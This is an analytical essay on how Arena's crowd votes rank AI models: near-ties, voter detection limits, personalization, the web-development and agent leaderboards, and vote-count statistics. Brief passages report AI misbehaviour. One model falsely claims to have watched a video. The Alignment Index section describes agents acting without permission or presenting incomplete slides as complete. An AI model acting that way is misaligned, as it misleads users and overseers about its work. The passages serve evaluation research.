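Gostev knew the questions were nonsense because he had set them as a test. Someone who asked one sincerely wouldn't know, and might prefer an answer that took it seriously. The models would differ a great deal on such a prompt, but voters could easily choose the worse answer. Harder or more revealing prompts therefore help only if the voter can recognize the better response.

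The most direct check would be to have specialists grade the answers that visitors voted on. The Berkeley graduate students did this only for ordinary prompts and unevenly matched models, so their agreement with the crowd doesn't show that specialists would agree with it on expert prompts and today's leading models. Rubrics, which list in advance what a good answer must contain, would make the grading more consistent. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) uses rubrics for 1,346 tasks from fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Arena has released 5,000 expert conversations, so outside specialists could write rubrics for a sample of them and see how often visitors chose the better answer.

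### Mistakes that anyone can see

Voters don't need expertise to catch some of the errors that models still make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people but that leading models sometimes get wrong. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. In others, the model has to follow an arrow, reorder a string of letters or answer a familiar riddle in which one detail has changed.

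The researchers, who work at Google, began with original questions that at least one of five strong models had answered incorrectly in May or June 2026. Four people then tried each question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers kept it only if at least three answered correctly. They also wrote variants that changed the names or the layout but required the same skill. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. People correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the test, typically in about a minute each.

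By November 2026, the five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions had been chosen to stump the models of early summer, but they now rarely stumped the best ones, which is what Gostev says happens with fixed tests.

Kelly and colleagues kept their test informative by measuring consistency. They estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Each of the five could answer at least one question in every family. When a leading model made errors in a family, they were usually in only one of the four versions, so the problem was mostly unreliability rather than a complete lack of the skill.

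These figures don't measure how often models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers chose questions that models had already failed. Most of the errors also involved images, which Arena's text leaderboard doesn't cover. Misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. But on question families without images, the nine most consistent models got all 16 answers right only 83–97% of the time.

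People and models have different weaknesses, which helps the defenders' case. People did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did the reverse. Voters are therefore well placed to catch many of the mistakes that strong models still make. When two answers disagree, the difference also shows voters where to look. If one model counts four mugs and the other counts five, a voter can count the mugs to see which is right.

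A battle is a poor way to measure reliability, though, because the visitor sees only one answer from each model to one version of the question. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led Arena's text leaderboard that month, scored 95.6% on a single try and 80.5% for consistency, against 97.8% and 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Carbon would fail to complete the full run in about one family in five and Astra in about one in thirteen. Suppose visitors put these same questions to both models, noticed every mistake and split their votes evenly when both answers were right or both were wrong. Astra would then win 51.1% of the votes, which is 50% plus half of the 2.2-point difference in single-try accuracy. That is a gap of about 8 points on Arena's scale.

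## The case that near-ties are a correct reading

A third position is that the small gaps between the leading models are accurate. Skeptics think voters miss the differences, and defenders think easy prompts hide them. On this view, the leading models are about equally useful for most of what people ask a chatbot, so a vote between them should come out nearly even. The shared-success rate s in the skeptics' formula would be close to 1, and the result would stay close even if every voter were an expert.

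### Altman on chat

Sam Altman gave the best-known version of this view on 14 August 2025, at a dinner with reporters a week after OpenAI released GPT-5. According to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), he said that models were "still getting better at a rapid rate" but had "already saturated the chat use case" and were "not gonna get much better". He added, "And maybe they're going to get worse," according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2025).

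Altman was describing a limit on one use of the models, and he rejected the idea that progress in general had hit a wall. He offered no measurements, and he had a reason to claim such a limit. Critics had just called GPT-5 a modest step, and a better model can't impress people much in a use that is already saturated. Still, OpenAI seems to have acted on the belief. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a later press report in which a senior employee said "Chat is dead" as the company turned toward agents that carry out tasks.

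Arena's votes may be the right measure for a company whose staff would mostly use a chat assistant to rewrite emails and answer simple questions. If the top model wins 51 of every 100 votes against the second, the staff would hardly notice which one they had, and the company could choose by price, speed or data protection. A harder test might exaggerate the difference by measuring work the staff never do.

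Voters can split evenly between two models and still be dissatisfied with both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that voters grew more likely to call both answers bad even when the two models hadn't changed, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes held steady in 2024.

A buyer also can't learn much from the overall rating about tasks that few visitors pose, because rare prompts hardly move it, as the expert prompts showed. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared 13 models' Arena ratings with their scores on eight skills. The average of the eight scores matched the ratings well, but some individual skills matched better than others. Visitors also rarely set tasks involving long documents, so a law firm that wants a model mainly for reviewing long contracts would learn little from the rating.

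### Indifference and disagreement

Two models can be "about equally useful" either because each voter finds them equally useful or because some voters clearly prefer one and the rest clearly prefer the other.

Suppose 60% of voters favor model A and choose it with probability 0.7, while the other 40% favor model B and choose it with probability 0.8. A's share of the vote is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, so the leaderboard would show no gap even though every voter has a clear preference. If each voter could use their favorite model, voters overall would get the answer they prefer 74% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74). If all the voters were indifferent, matching them to models this way would gain nothing.

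A single rating per model can't show this difference. Bradley–Terry assumes that a model's chance of winning doesn't depend on who is voting, an assumption that *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) calls "fundamentally at odds with heterogeneous preferences".

More votes of the same kind wouldn't help either. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that when anonymous voters must choose one of two answers, an even split is compatible with random choices, a lasting division of opinion, or voters who would have called it a tie. A tie button reveals the last group, provided that people use it. To detect a lasting division, researchers need to ask the same person twice:

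| Who is voting | A's share | Two different voters disagree | One voter, asked twice, disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The 60–40 example above | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Half always pick A and half always pick B | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Arena collects one vote per battle, so it doesn't produce the last column.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of answers. Leaving out pairs on which people had at most slight preferences, they found disagreement about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and traced most to taste or unclear requests rather than mistakes. For example, judges disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer was the better response to a question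 about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace as a gift. These disagreements are about individual answers, however, and a judge may not favor the same model each time. Someone who wants a short answer about necklaces may want a long one about tax.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users found the new model cold and robotic. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* described the response as the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. The day after the release, OpenAI announced that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

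The people complaining knew which model they were using, and some had grown attached to the old one. An anonymous developer built a website to find out which model they would prefer without seeing the names. It showed visitors two answers to the same prompt and asked them to vote for one. After judging 5, 10 or 20 pairs, visitors learned which model they had favored. According to VentureBeat, the developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise people could easily tell them apart.

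A slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. Technical users tended to like its directness, while people who wanted emotional support or creative help often still chose GPT-4o. These results are informal, since people decided whether to post them. Even a long session is weak evidence of one person's preference, because someone voting at random on 20 pairs would split them 12–8 or more unevenly about half the time.

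Surge AI ran a more careful comparison, in which 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations without knowing which model was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and rated 9% as ties. Surge AI described this as a clear preference for GPT-4o, but random choices would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

The evaluators' reasons suggest disagreement more than indifference. One wanted practical advice about dating and found GPT-4o's reassurance excessive. Another felt that GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability behind a question, while GPT-5 had only met a "need for logic". These explanations are not conclusive. Surge AI required evaluators to explain their ratings, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people sometimes construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out.

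Both tests also left out much of what GPT-5 did better. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on a test of real-world coding, while GPT-4o scored 30.8%. But Surge AI asked only for personal topics such as life advice and venting, and the website used the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that this version was much less of an advance than the reasoning one. The near-tie may well be right for personal conversation, but it is not a reliable guide for programmers.

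Altman responded to the backlash by writing that "there isn't one model that works for everyone". This differs from his remark about saturation, which implies that a better-suited model would hardly help anyone. If people want different things, many of them could still gain a good deal from a model that suits them.

### What people gain from a better match

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated that gain from Arena's votes, using 128,317 English-language battles among 105 models from June–August 2024 and April–July 2025. They recorded 13 features of each answer, including length, tables, emoji, links and hedging. An AI judge also scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. A second AI judge put 81% of the answers in the same low, middle or high band as the first, though the two often disagreed about middling answers.

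The researchers then assumed that each voter places a value V on an answer:

V = value of its style + value of the model's other qualities − a × L

L is the loss from scoring below 10 for accuracy, and a is how much the voter cares about accuracy. The chance of choosing answer A over answer B, if the voter doesn't reject both, is 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)). This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, but with each model's rating replaced by V, which depends on the voter and the particular answer. Fradkin and colleagues looked for the spread of tastes across all voters that best explained the votes, rather than estimating each person's tastes.

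Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, but mainly when one of the answers was inaccurate. All else equal, a voter with average tastes would choose an answer scoring 7 for accuracy over one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect answer over one scoring 7 in only 57%. An estimated 16% of voters gave accuracy no weight, although a model in which 10% slightly preferred less accurate answers fits the votes about equally well. Voters often disagreed about style. Adding a table would raise an answer's chance of winning to 54% with the average voter, but 42% of voters would prefer the answer without it.

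To see what matching could achieve, the researchers had ten models answer 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimated spread. They compared each way of choosing an answer with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user:

| How the answer is chosen | Predicted win rate against always using Gemini |
|---|---|
| The best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
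| One model per user, chosen by that user's tastes | 55% |
| The best of ten models' answers for that user | 65% |
| The best of ten answers from Gemini for that user | 61% |

Gemini was not the best single model for 53% of the simulated users. Giving each user their best model won 55% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 35 rating points. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard, although the leaderboard covers different models. The higher figure of 65% requires generating ten answers and discarding nine, and ten attempts by Gemini alone achieve a large part of that gain.

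A cheaper method is to tell one model what the user likes. On a subset of 100 prompts, Gemini given these instructions beat ordinary Gemini 68% of the time. Choosing for each user among several models' answers, written with and without instructions, raised the figure to 77%. A service would first have to learn each user's tastes. In a simulation, 40 votes per user were enough to choose among ten models' answers with a 60% win rate.

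The models chosen to suit each user and prompt averaged 63 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 70 for Gemini. People could therefore prefer answers from models that did worse on tests with answer keys.

Accuracy varied far more within models than between them. Among the 20 models with the most answers, average scores ranged from 6.5 to 8.8, but differences between these averages explained only 9% of the variation in scores. Some questions are hard for every model, which explains part of the rest, and chance also matters. When nine models answered 497 prompts five times each, differences between repeated answers from the same model accounted for 25% of the variation in how much an average user would value the answers, while models' overall advantages accounted for 7%. So a single battle is a poor guide to which model is better, even if the voter judges both answers correctly.

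These win rates are all predictions from the estimated tastes, because the researchers collected no new votes. They also assumed that a person's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next, which they couldn't confirm with their data. Some of the apparent disagreement between people may instead come from individuals wanting different things at different times.

More direct evidence of lasting disagreement is weak. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users and found an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall Bradley–Terry ranking. But these users averaged 59 questions each, spread over 20 models, or about six battles per model. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same tastes. Fitting chess-style ratings to the same votes gave a correlation of 0.43.

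*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of decisive votes in a 2025 Arena dataset cancel against an opposite vote on the same two models. That would also happen if every voter had the same 64% chance of choosing the stronger model, since every 100 votes would split 64 to 36, and 36 votes on each side would cancel. The paper finds much larger gaps between models when votes are grouped by language, but a model may write better Spanish than Arabic, which is a difference in ability rather than taste.

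### Mistakes that surface after the vote

Voters who report their preferences perfectly may still discover a mistake only after voting, like the visitor with the cake pan. Another Arena visitor asked when player number 4 came up to bat in a YouTube video. The model couldn't watch videos, but it claimed to have watched this one and answered 15:48. The AI judge scored the answer 0. A visitor who voted before opening the video would have seen only a direct, seemingly helpful reply.

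The same problem affects the personalization results. Fradkin and colleagues note that their estimates give a link the same value whether or not it works. Someone who votes for an answer because it cites a source may discover only later that the page doesn't exist. Links accounted for 42% of the gain from telling Gemini a user's tastes, and if links were worth nothing, the 68% win rate would fall to 61%.

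Supporters of the third position can reply that mistakes found after the vote matter little for a poem or a rewritten email, which people can judge by reading. Such mistakes also don't change the comparison if both models make them equally often. But models can differ a great deal in how often they make them, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o did on short factual questions. Suppose two assistants tie in the vote, but staff later have to redo 2% of the first one's answers and 6% of the second one's. Over 1,000 answers, the second assistant causes 40 extra corrections. The company could learn this by keeping a record of corrections, but not from Arena's votes.

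## Have the models converged, or have the voters reached their limit?

Votes alone can't show whether two models that tie on Arena's text leaderboard are equally good or voters are missing a difference. Other evidence comes from tests with answer keys and from Arena's leaderboards for web development and agents, where people can try out a program or follow a job until it is done. All of these show large differences between models that tie on text, so the leading models have not converged in capability, though they may still have converged on the requests that most visitors make.

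### One text rating for nine months of models

In the week of 16–22 November 2026, the top ten text models were rated between 1501 and 1527, according to IT之家, which republishes Arena's weekly standings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were first and second, another Gemini 4 model was third, and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth. Anthropic's models filled the other six places, with only 5 points between the highest and lowest of the six.

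Two of the six, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2, were both rated 1503. Opus 4.6 had been on the leaderboard since February, according to Arena's changelog. Fable 5.2 joined on 19 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Arena's more recent updates. Fable 5.2 had 5,216 votes and Opus 4.6 had 84,188, so their ratings had margins of error of 9 and 3 points respectively. The margin of error for the difference between them is about 9.5 points. Even if Fable 5.2 were 9.5 points better, it would win only 51.4% of decisive votes against a model nine months older.

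Benchmarks put Fable 5.2 well ahead of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record, 169, so Opus 4.6 must be at least 5 points behind Fable 5.2. The gap is probably larger, because Epoch estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, or roughly 10 points over the nine months between the two models.

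The companies at the top of the index also differ from those at the top of Arena's text leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2 on the index by 17 November, but no OpenAI model was in the text top ten. Gemini 4 Argon was second on text and had been on Arena since 30 September, but it had not taken the index record.

Both rankings could be right, since Arena presents the text leaderboard as a guide to "everyday chat". But the tie means that a text rating can't be treated as a measure of general capability.

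### When voters can run the result

On the web-development leaderboard, visitors ask for a website or an app and vote between two working versions. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes an earlier version of this process, in which Arena ran each model's code on a virtual machine and showed visitors the result, including any errors. Visitors who couldn't read the code could still see when a button didn't work.

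The leading models are much further apart on web development. In the same November week, the top ten's scores ranged from 1743 to 1824, a gap of 81 points compared with 26 on text. The first-placed model would beat the tenth in 61% of decisive votes, compared with 54% on text. Fable 5.2 came first, but its 5-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 was well within the margin of error.

Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon also swapped places between text and web development. Carbon led by 24 points on text, enough to win 53% of decisive votes between the two. Fable 5.2 led by 55 points on web development, enough to win 58%. Chance would not readily explain either lead.

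The contrast is sharpest among the six Anthropic models. The table below compares their November text ratings with web-development ratings from various dates in 2026. The March figure comes from Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026), a third-party copy of the standings, and the early June figure comes from Arena (2026).

| Anthropic model | Joined the text leaderboard | Text rating, 16–22 November | Web-development rating |
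|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 1503 | 1548 (March) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 1501 | 1567 (5 June) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 1504 | 1654 (19 June) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 1503 | 1742 (9–15 November) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 1506 | 1819 (16–22 November) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 1503 | 1824 (16–22 November) |

The web-development ratings of Anthropic's successive models have risen by 276 points since February, while the text ratings of the same models show no progress.

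Some of that rise could come from drift in the scale, since the readings are from different dates. MiniMax M3, another company's model, lost 23 points between the early June page and the one that Arena (2026) published two weeks later. In July, Arena also recalculated Fable 5's web-development rating from votes cast since the start of that month. Changes of this size could make neighboring rows hard to tell apart, but they are far too small to explain the whole rise.

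### The same subject, read instead of run

Web development might separate models because coding is harder than chat, or because voters can try out what they are judging. Arena's text leaderboard has a category for prompts about software and IT, which allows a rough comparison.

The top models score close together in this category, though they should spread out here too if the subject were what mattered. On 22 November, the top ten ranged from 1549 to 1531, according to Arena, an even smaller gap than on the overall text leaderboard. Fable 5.2 was not in the top fifteen, and Opus 4.6 was 3 points above the newer Opus 5.5.

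The models in places 13 to 15 show how much such a ranking can conceal. Their web-development ratings come from the previous week's standings in IT之家:

| Model | Text rating on software prompts | Web-development rating |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1529 | 1625 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 1528 | 1687 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1527 | 1764 |

People who read GPT-6 Astra's and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's answers to software questions had almost no preference between them. But going by the ratings, people who tried out their web apps would choose GPT-6 Astra's 69% of the time.

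This is good evidence that models can tie on text and still differ in ways ordinary people recognize once they see the finished product. It doesn't prove that the text voters were mistaken, because the two groups asked for different things. A text voter might ask what an error message means, which all three models may explain equally well, while a web-development voter asks for a whole working app.

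Arena could separate the two explanations by taking one set of coding requests and showing some voters the code and others the running programs. The share of requests on which both models succeed would be the same for both groups, so a wider gap between the models among voters who ran the programs would show how much the voters who only read the code had missed.

### Other reasons for the wider gaps

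Gaps between models' ratings are easier to compare across web development and text than the ratings themselves, because both scales use the same unit, but a rating of 1824 on web development is not "better" than 1527 on text. Several things besides the models' ability to write working software can widen or narrow these gaps.

A model's rating can depend on how long it reasons before it answers, which its developer lets users set. In the standings for 9–15 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a web-development rating of 1772 at the "xHigh" setting and 1715 at "High". The extra reasoning added 57 points, slightly more than Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 ran at "xHigh" and Carbon at "High", so part of that lead may come from the settings.

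Extra reasoning seems to matter much less to people who read the answers. On the text leaderboard's software prompts, Opus 4.6 at "High" scored only 2 points above the version listed without a reasoning setting, and for Opus 4.7 the difference was 9 points. Reasoning settings therefore probably don't explain why Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 tie on text. If anything, they should have helped Fable 5.2, which was set to "Max" there while Opus 4.6 was set to "High".

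Appearance also affects votes on web apps. A visitor comparing two apps sees the colors and layout before discovering whether everything works, so a good-looking app with a hidden fault could win. Arena's public dataset has style-controlled ratings for text but not for web development. Some of the 81-point gap may therefore reflect visual taste, which is a legitimate part of web design but separate from whether the program works correctly.

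Ties, which pull ratings together, could also contribute if visitors used the tie button more often for written answers than for apps.

### Agent tasks

Arena's agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses no pairwise votes. People give an agent a task, such as debugging a program or researching a topic, and it works through many steps with tools. Arena randomly chooses the model in charge of each session. Since users don't pick the model, differences in session results should come from the models and not from their users.

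The method that Arena published at the launch draws on five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbers their complaints
- whether the agent carries out corrections
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

For each signal, Arena compares the model's sessions with the average across models, then averages the five differences into a score called "net improvement". An average model scores zero, so a score of 27% is not a win rate or a success rate, and no formula converts it into rating points.

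Fable 5.2 is again far ahead on long tasks that people see through to a result. It led this leaderboard with 27.4% in the week of 16–22 November, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 19.1% and Gemini 4 Neon with 18.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranks first on text, scored 16.9% the week before.

A large part of this lead still comes from users' opinions. In the standings for 9–15 November, Fable 5.2 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 19.5%. On the praise signal alone, they scored 74.4% and 40.7%. If the overall score is a plain average of five signals, praise accounts for almost 7 of the 11 points between them, and Fable 5.2's praise score had a margin of error of nearly 13 points. However, users form these opinions after seeing the agent's work, so they are better placed to judge than someone who votes after reading two answers.

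The scores are also hard to compare over time because Arena has changed how it calculates them. In the autumn, it redefined the signals for corrections and failed commands. On 18 November, it dropped the signal for calls to nonexistent tools, because leading models now rarely make them, and began anchoring scores to a fixed set of established models. Fable 5.2's score fell from 30.5% to 27.4% over a period that includes the November changes, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that users had become less satisfied.

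Even people who work with an agent for a whole session can miss its failures. Arena's separate Alignment Index counts how often agents act without permission or misrepresent what they have done. Until 17 November, Arena relied on users' objections to find such cases. According to Releasebot, AI judges from several laboratories now read each sampled session in full. One failure they look for is an agent that is given notes with eight points and told to include everything, but covers only seven and presents the slides as complete. A user who doesn't count the points would have no reason to object.

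Measured failure rates rose for most models after the change, but Arena broadened its definitions at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much users had overlooked. The order of the models stayed broadly the same, so users' oversights had apparently not favored some models enough to change the ranking much.

### A year of top ratings

If voters were reaching a limit, the top text rating should climb more slowly than before while other measures of progress keep rising. The available figures fit that pattern. The earliest figures in the table below come from a December 2025 copy of Arena's text standings and from LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), and the September figure comes from Arena.

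| Date | Top text rating | Top web-development rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | 1491 | |
| 9 January 2026 | | 1511 |
| March 2026 | 1502 | 1548 |
| 19 June 2026 | | 1654 |
| September 2026 | 1506 | |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 1527 | 1824 |

The top text rating rose 36 points in almost a year, and the top web-development rating rose 313 points in ten months. A 36-point lead means winning about 55% of decisive votes, and a 313-point lead means winning about 86%.

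The top text ratings used to rise much faster. According to Arena, the average of the five highest rose by roughly 180 points a year, from a little over 1000 in May 2023 to about 1474 in December 2025. Over the following year it rose by only 42 points, to 1515. Growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not slow in the same way, and Fable 5.2's record score was above the earlier trend.

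Arena changed its method several times during the year, which could have distorted the text series. In January it began to apply its vote filters more consistently, which had little effect on the rankings. In May it made a larger change, adding votes from converted single-model chats. Arena found that the prompts in those chats were longer, harder and more likely to involve coding. It also had to correct for two new biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

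These changes don't explain the slowdown. The votes added in May were all decisive and came from harder prompts, both of which should push ratings apart. The scale also barely moved. Opus 4.6 led the text leaderboard in March at 1502, and was at 1505 in September and 1503 in late November. After eight months of new models, the leader was only 24 points higher.

The September and November readings are evidence that voters still notice some differences between models. The top text rating rose by 21 points in those two months, more than in the nine months before, because of Google's Gemini 4 models. Voters clearly liked something about them, but it may not have been greater capability, since other models led the capability index.

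### Harder to please, but no worse at choosing

Voters may have changed as the models improved. If they had become careless, they would have grown worse at telling the same two models apart. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,260,967 votes that Arena collected from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models. They used only pairs in which neither model had changed, because each either was a dated, fixed version or had public weights.

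Their account of a vote has two parts. A voter compares the answers with each other, and also with a minimum standard, r. If q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, the voter chooses "both are bad" when:

max(q_A, q_B) < r

A higher standard produces more rejections of the same two models. It need not change which of them wins when the voter does choose.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes that picked a winner, while the share of ties stayed level.

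The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The estimated change was 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, so a change of more than about 2 points in either direction over the seven and a half months of data is unlikely. Rejections rose by about 14 points in the same months. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and it had only partly recovered by December.

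Chen and colleagues then looked for other causes. After they allowed for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, rejections still rose by 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts, they rose by 1.30 points a month. Changes to the website didn't account for the rise either. But people may have begun to ask for things that the difficulty labels don't capture, which can't be checked because the log contains no text.

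The researchers also followed individual voters through an identifier based on network address, and found that votes from the same identifier became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The later people arrived, the more likely they were to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. Meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make someone harsher in the next. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rise gradually as they get used to better AI, though the votes can't show whether people now expect more or simply read more closely.

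Rising standards can hide progress. The average model in the battles of August 2024 was 245 rating points above the average model of May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often, in 20.6% of battles compared with 19.4%. Gostev reported a later fall in rejections among Arena's top 25 models, which is more impressive if standards kept rising. The agent leaderboard's approval signal has the same problem, because users also judge against a standard when they approve or disapprove, and an approval may be harder to earn in November than in June.

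The flat 2024 result shows that voters did not lose their ability to rank those older models, which rules out one argument the skeptics could have made. But the skeptics' main claim is that differences become harder to see as models improve, and a study of unchanged models can't test that.

The models in the study were also much easier to tell apart. The stronger model in a pair won 66.7% of decisive votes on average, which corresponds to a gap of about 120 rating points. That average excludes pairs less than 20 points apart. The same rule would exclude 39 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten leading text models of November 2026.

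The study also used the votes to decide which model was stronger. If one model made fewer mistakes than another but voters never noticed, the two would have similar ratings and the researchers would have left the pair out. The result therefore shows that voters kept noticing the differences they had noticed before, but the study could not detect differences they had always missed.

Chen and colleagues suggest showing people answers with known flaws to find out whether voters have raised their standards or started to read more closely. Using the same design with pairs of answers from the leading models of 2026 would give a direct estimate of the detection rate.

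## What more votes can and cannot repair

Arena can rank two closely rated models in the wrong order because of noise or bias. Noise is chance variation, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Bias, such as a liking for the weaker model's style, stays the same size however many people vote. More votes will therefore settle some of Arena's near-ties, but others would stay in the wrong order even with unlimited votes.

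### How many votes a small gap needs

If two models are equally popular, each one's share of 100 votes will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points. This typical difference, called the standard error, is 0.5/√n for n votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. With 10,000 votes, it falls to 0.5 percentage points.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a working rule for comparing two models head to head:

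n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here n is the number of decisive votes between the two models and δ is the preference margin. With that many votes, a standard test will detect the lead 90% of the time, and it would wrongly report a difference between two equal models 5% of the time.

The 2.63 in Lee's rule comes from how large the margin must be relative to the noise. To pass the test, the observed share must be at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. For this to happen 90% of the time, the true share must be 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold. The margin must therefore equal 3.24 × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives the rule.

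| Rating gap | δ | Decisive head-to-head votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.140 | 130 |
| 24 points | 0.034 | 2,200 |
| 7 points | 0.010 | 26,000 |
| 2 points | 0.003 | 320,000 |

The top two text models were 7 points apart in late November 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points. With only 1,000 head-to-head votes, the test would detect a real 7-point lead about one time in ten. Lee therefore recommends calling such a comparison too small to settle the question, not treating it as evidence that the models are equal.

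A small gap between models can still be detected with enough votes. Arena's top model is rated 50 points above its 50th, which gives it a 57% chance of beating that model under Arena's formula. About 510 head-to-head votes would be enough to detect that advantage. Moondra and colleagues put the chance at only 53% and wrongly conclude from it that the top 50 models are "statistically indistinguishable."

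Lee also looked at how common narrow margins were in earlier Arena votes. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less, where 0.10 is a 60–40 split, or about 70 rating points. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Six pairs are too few for a precise percentage, and Lee notes that one-sided contests tended to attract more votes, so close pairs may have been more common in the full data. Any two of the ten leading text models are now much less than 70 points apart.

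These narrow margins did not widen as votes came in. Lee found a correlation of 0.93 between pairs' margins after 50 votes and their final margins, and every pair that was close after 50 votes was still close after 200. The later votes only made the estimates of these small gaps more precise.

Close results also occur when people can run what they are judging. On BigCodeArena, where voters see programs run, 41% of pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less. Lee included pairs with as few as ten votes, so many of these margins are rough estimates. Still, working programs may not always separate models as widely as they do on Arena's web-development leaderboard.

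### Pooling votes from many opponents

Arena doesn't need 26,000 votes for every pair of models, because it calculates each model's rating from its battles against all its opponents. If model A beats model C more often than model B does, that is evidence that A is stronger than B, even if A and B have never been compared directly.

Pooling votes across pairs of models can greatly reduce the number needed. Ten models form 45 pairs, and testing each pair separately for a 7-point gap would take about 1.17 million votes. If every pair is compared equally often and the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly, pooling gives the same precision with about 234,000 votes, or 5,200 per pair. But Arena can list a new model after 1,000 votes, when the margin of error is still roughly 20 points, nearly the full range of scores in the top ten.

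Pooling votes works only if one score per model correctly predicts its results against every opponent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They suspected that a single score would fail for near-copies, such as two versions of the same model. The reasoning comes from an example by the economist Gérard Debreu, in which people choose between two recordings of the same piece of music. Listeners compare the recordings on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more consistently than its general appeal would suggest. When either recording competes with a different kind of music, personal taste matters much more.

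To measure the effect, the researchers added a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

Ordinary Bradley–Terry sets k to 1 for every pair. Bakshi and colleagues kept it at 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for related ones. They found a k of 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B's results against other models implied that it would beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, a lead of 73 rating points. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes, a lead of 105 points.

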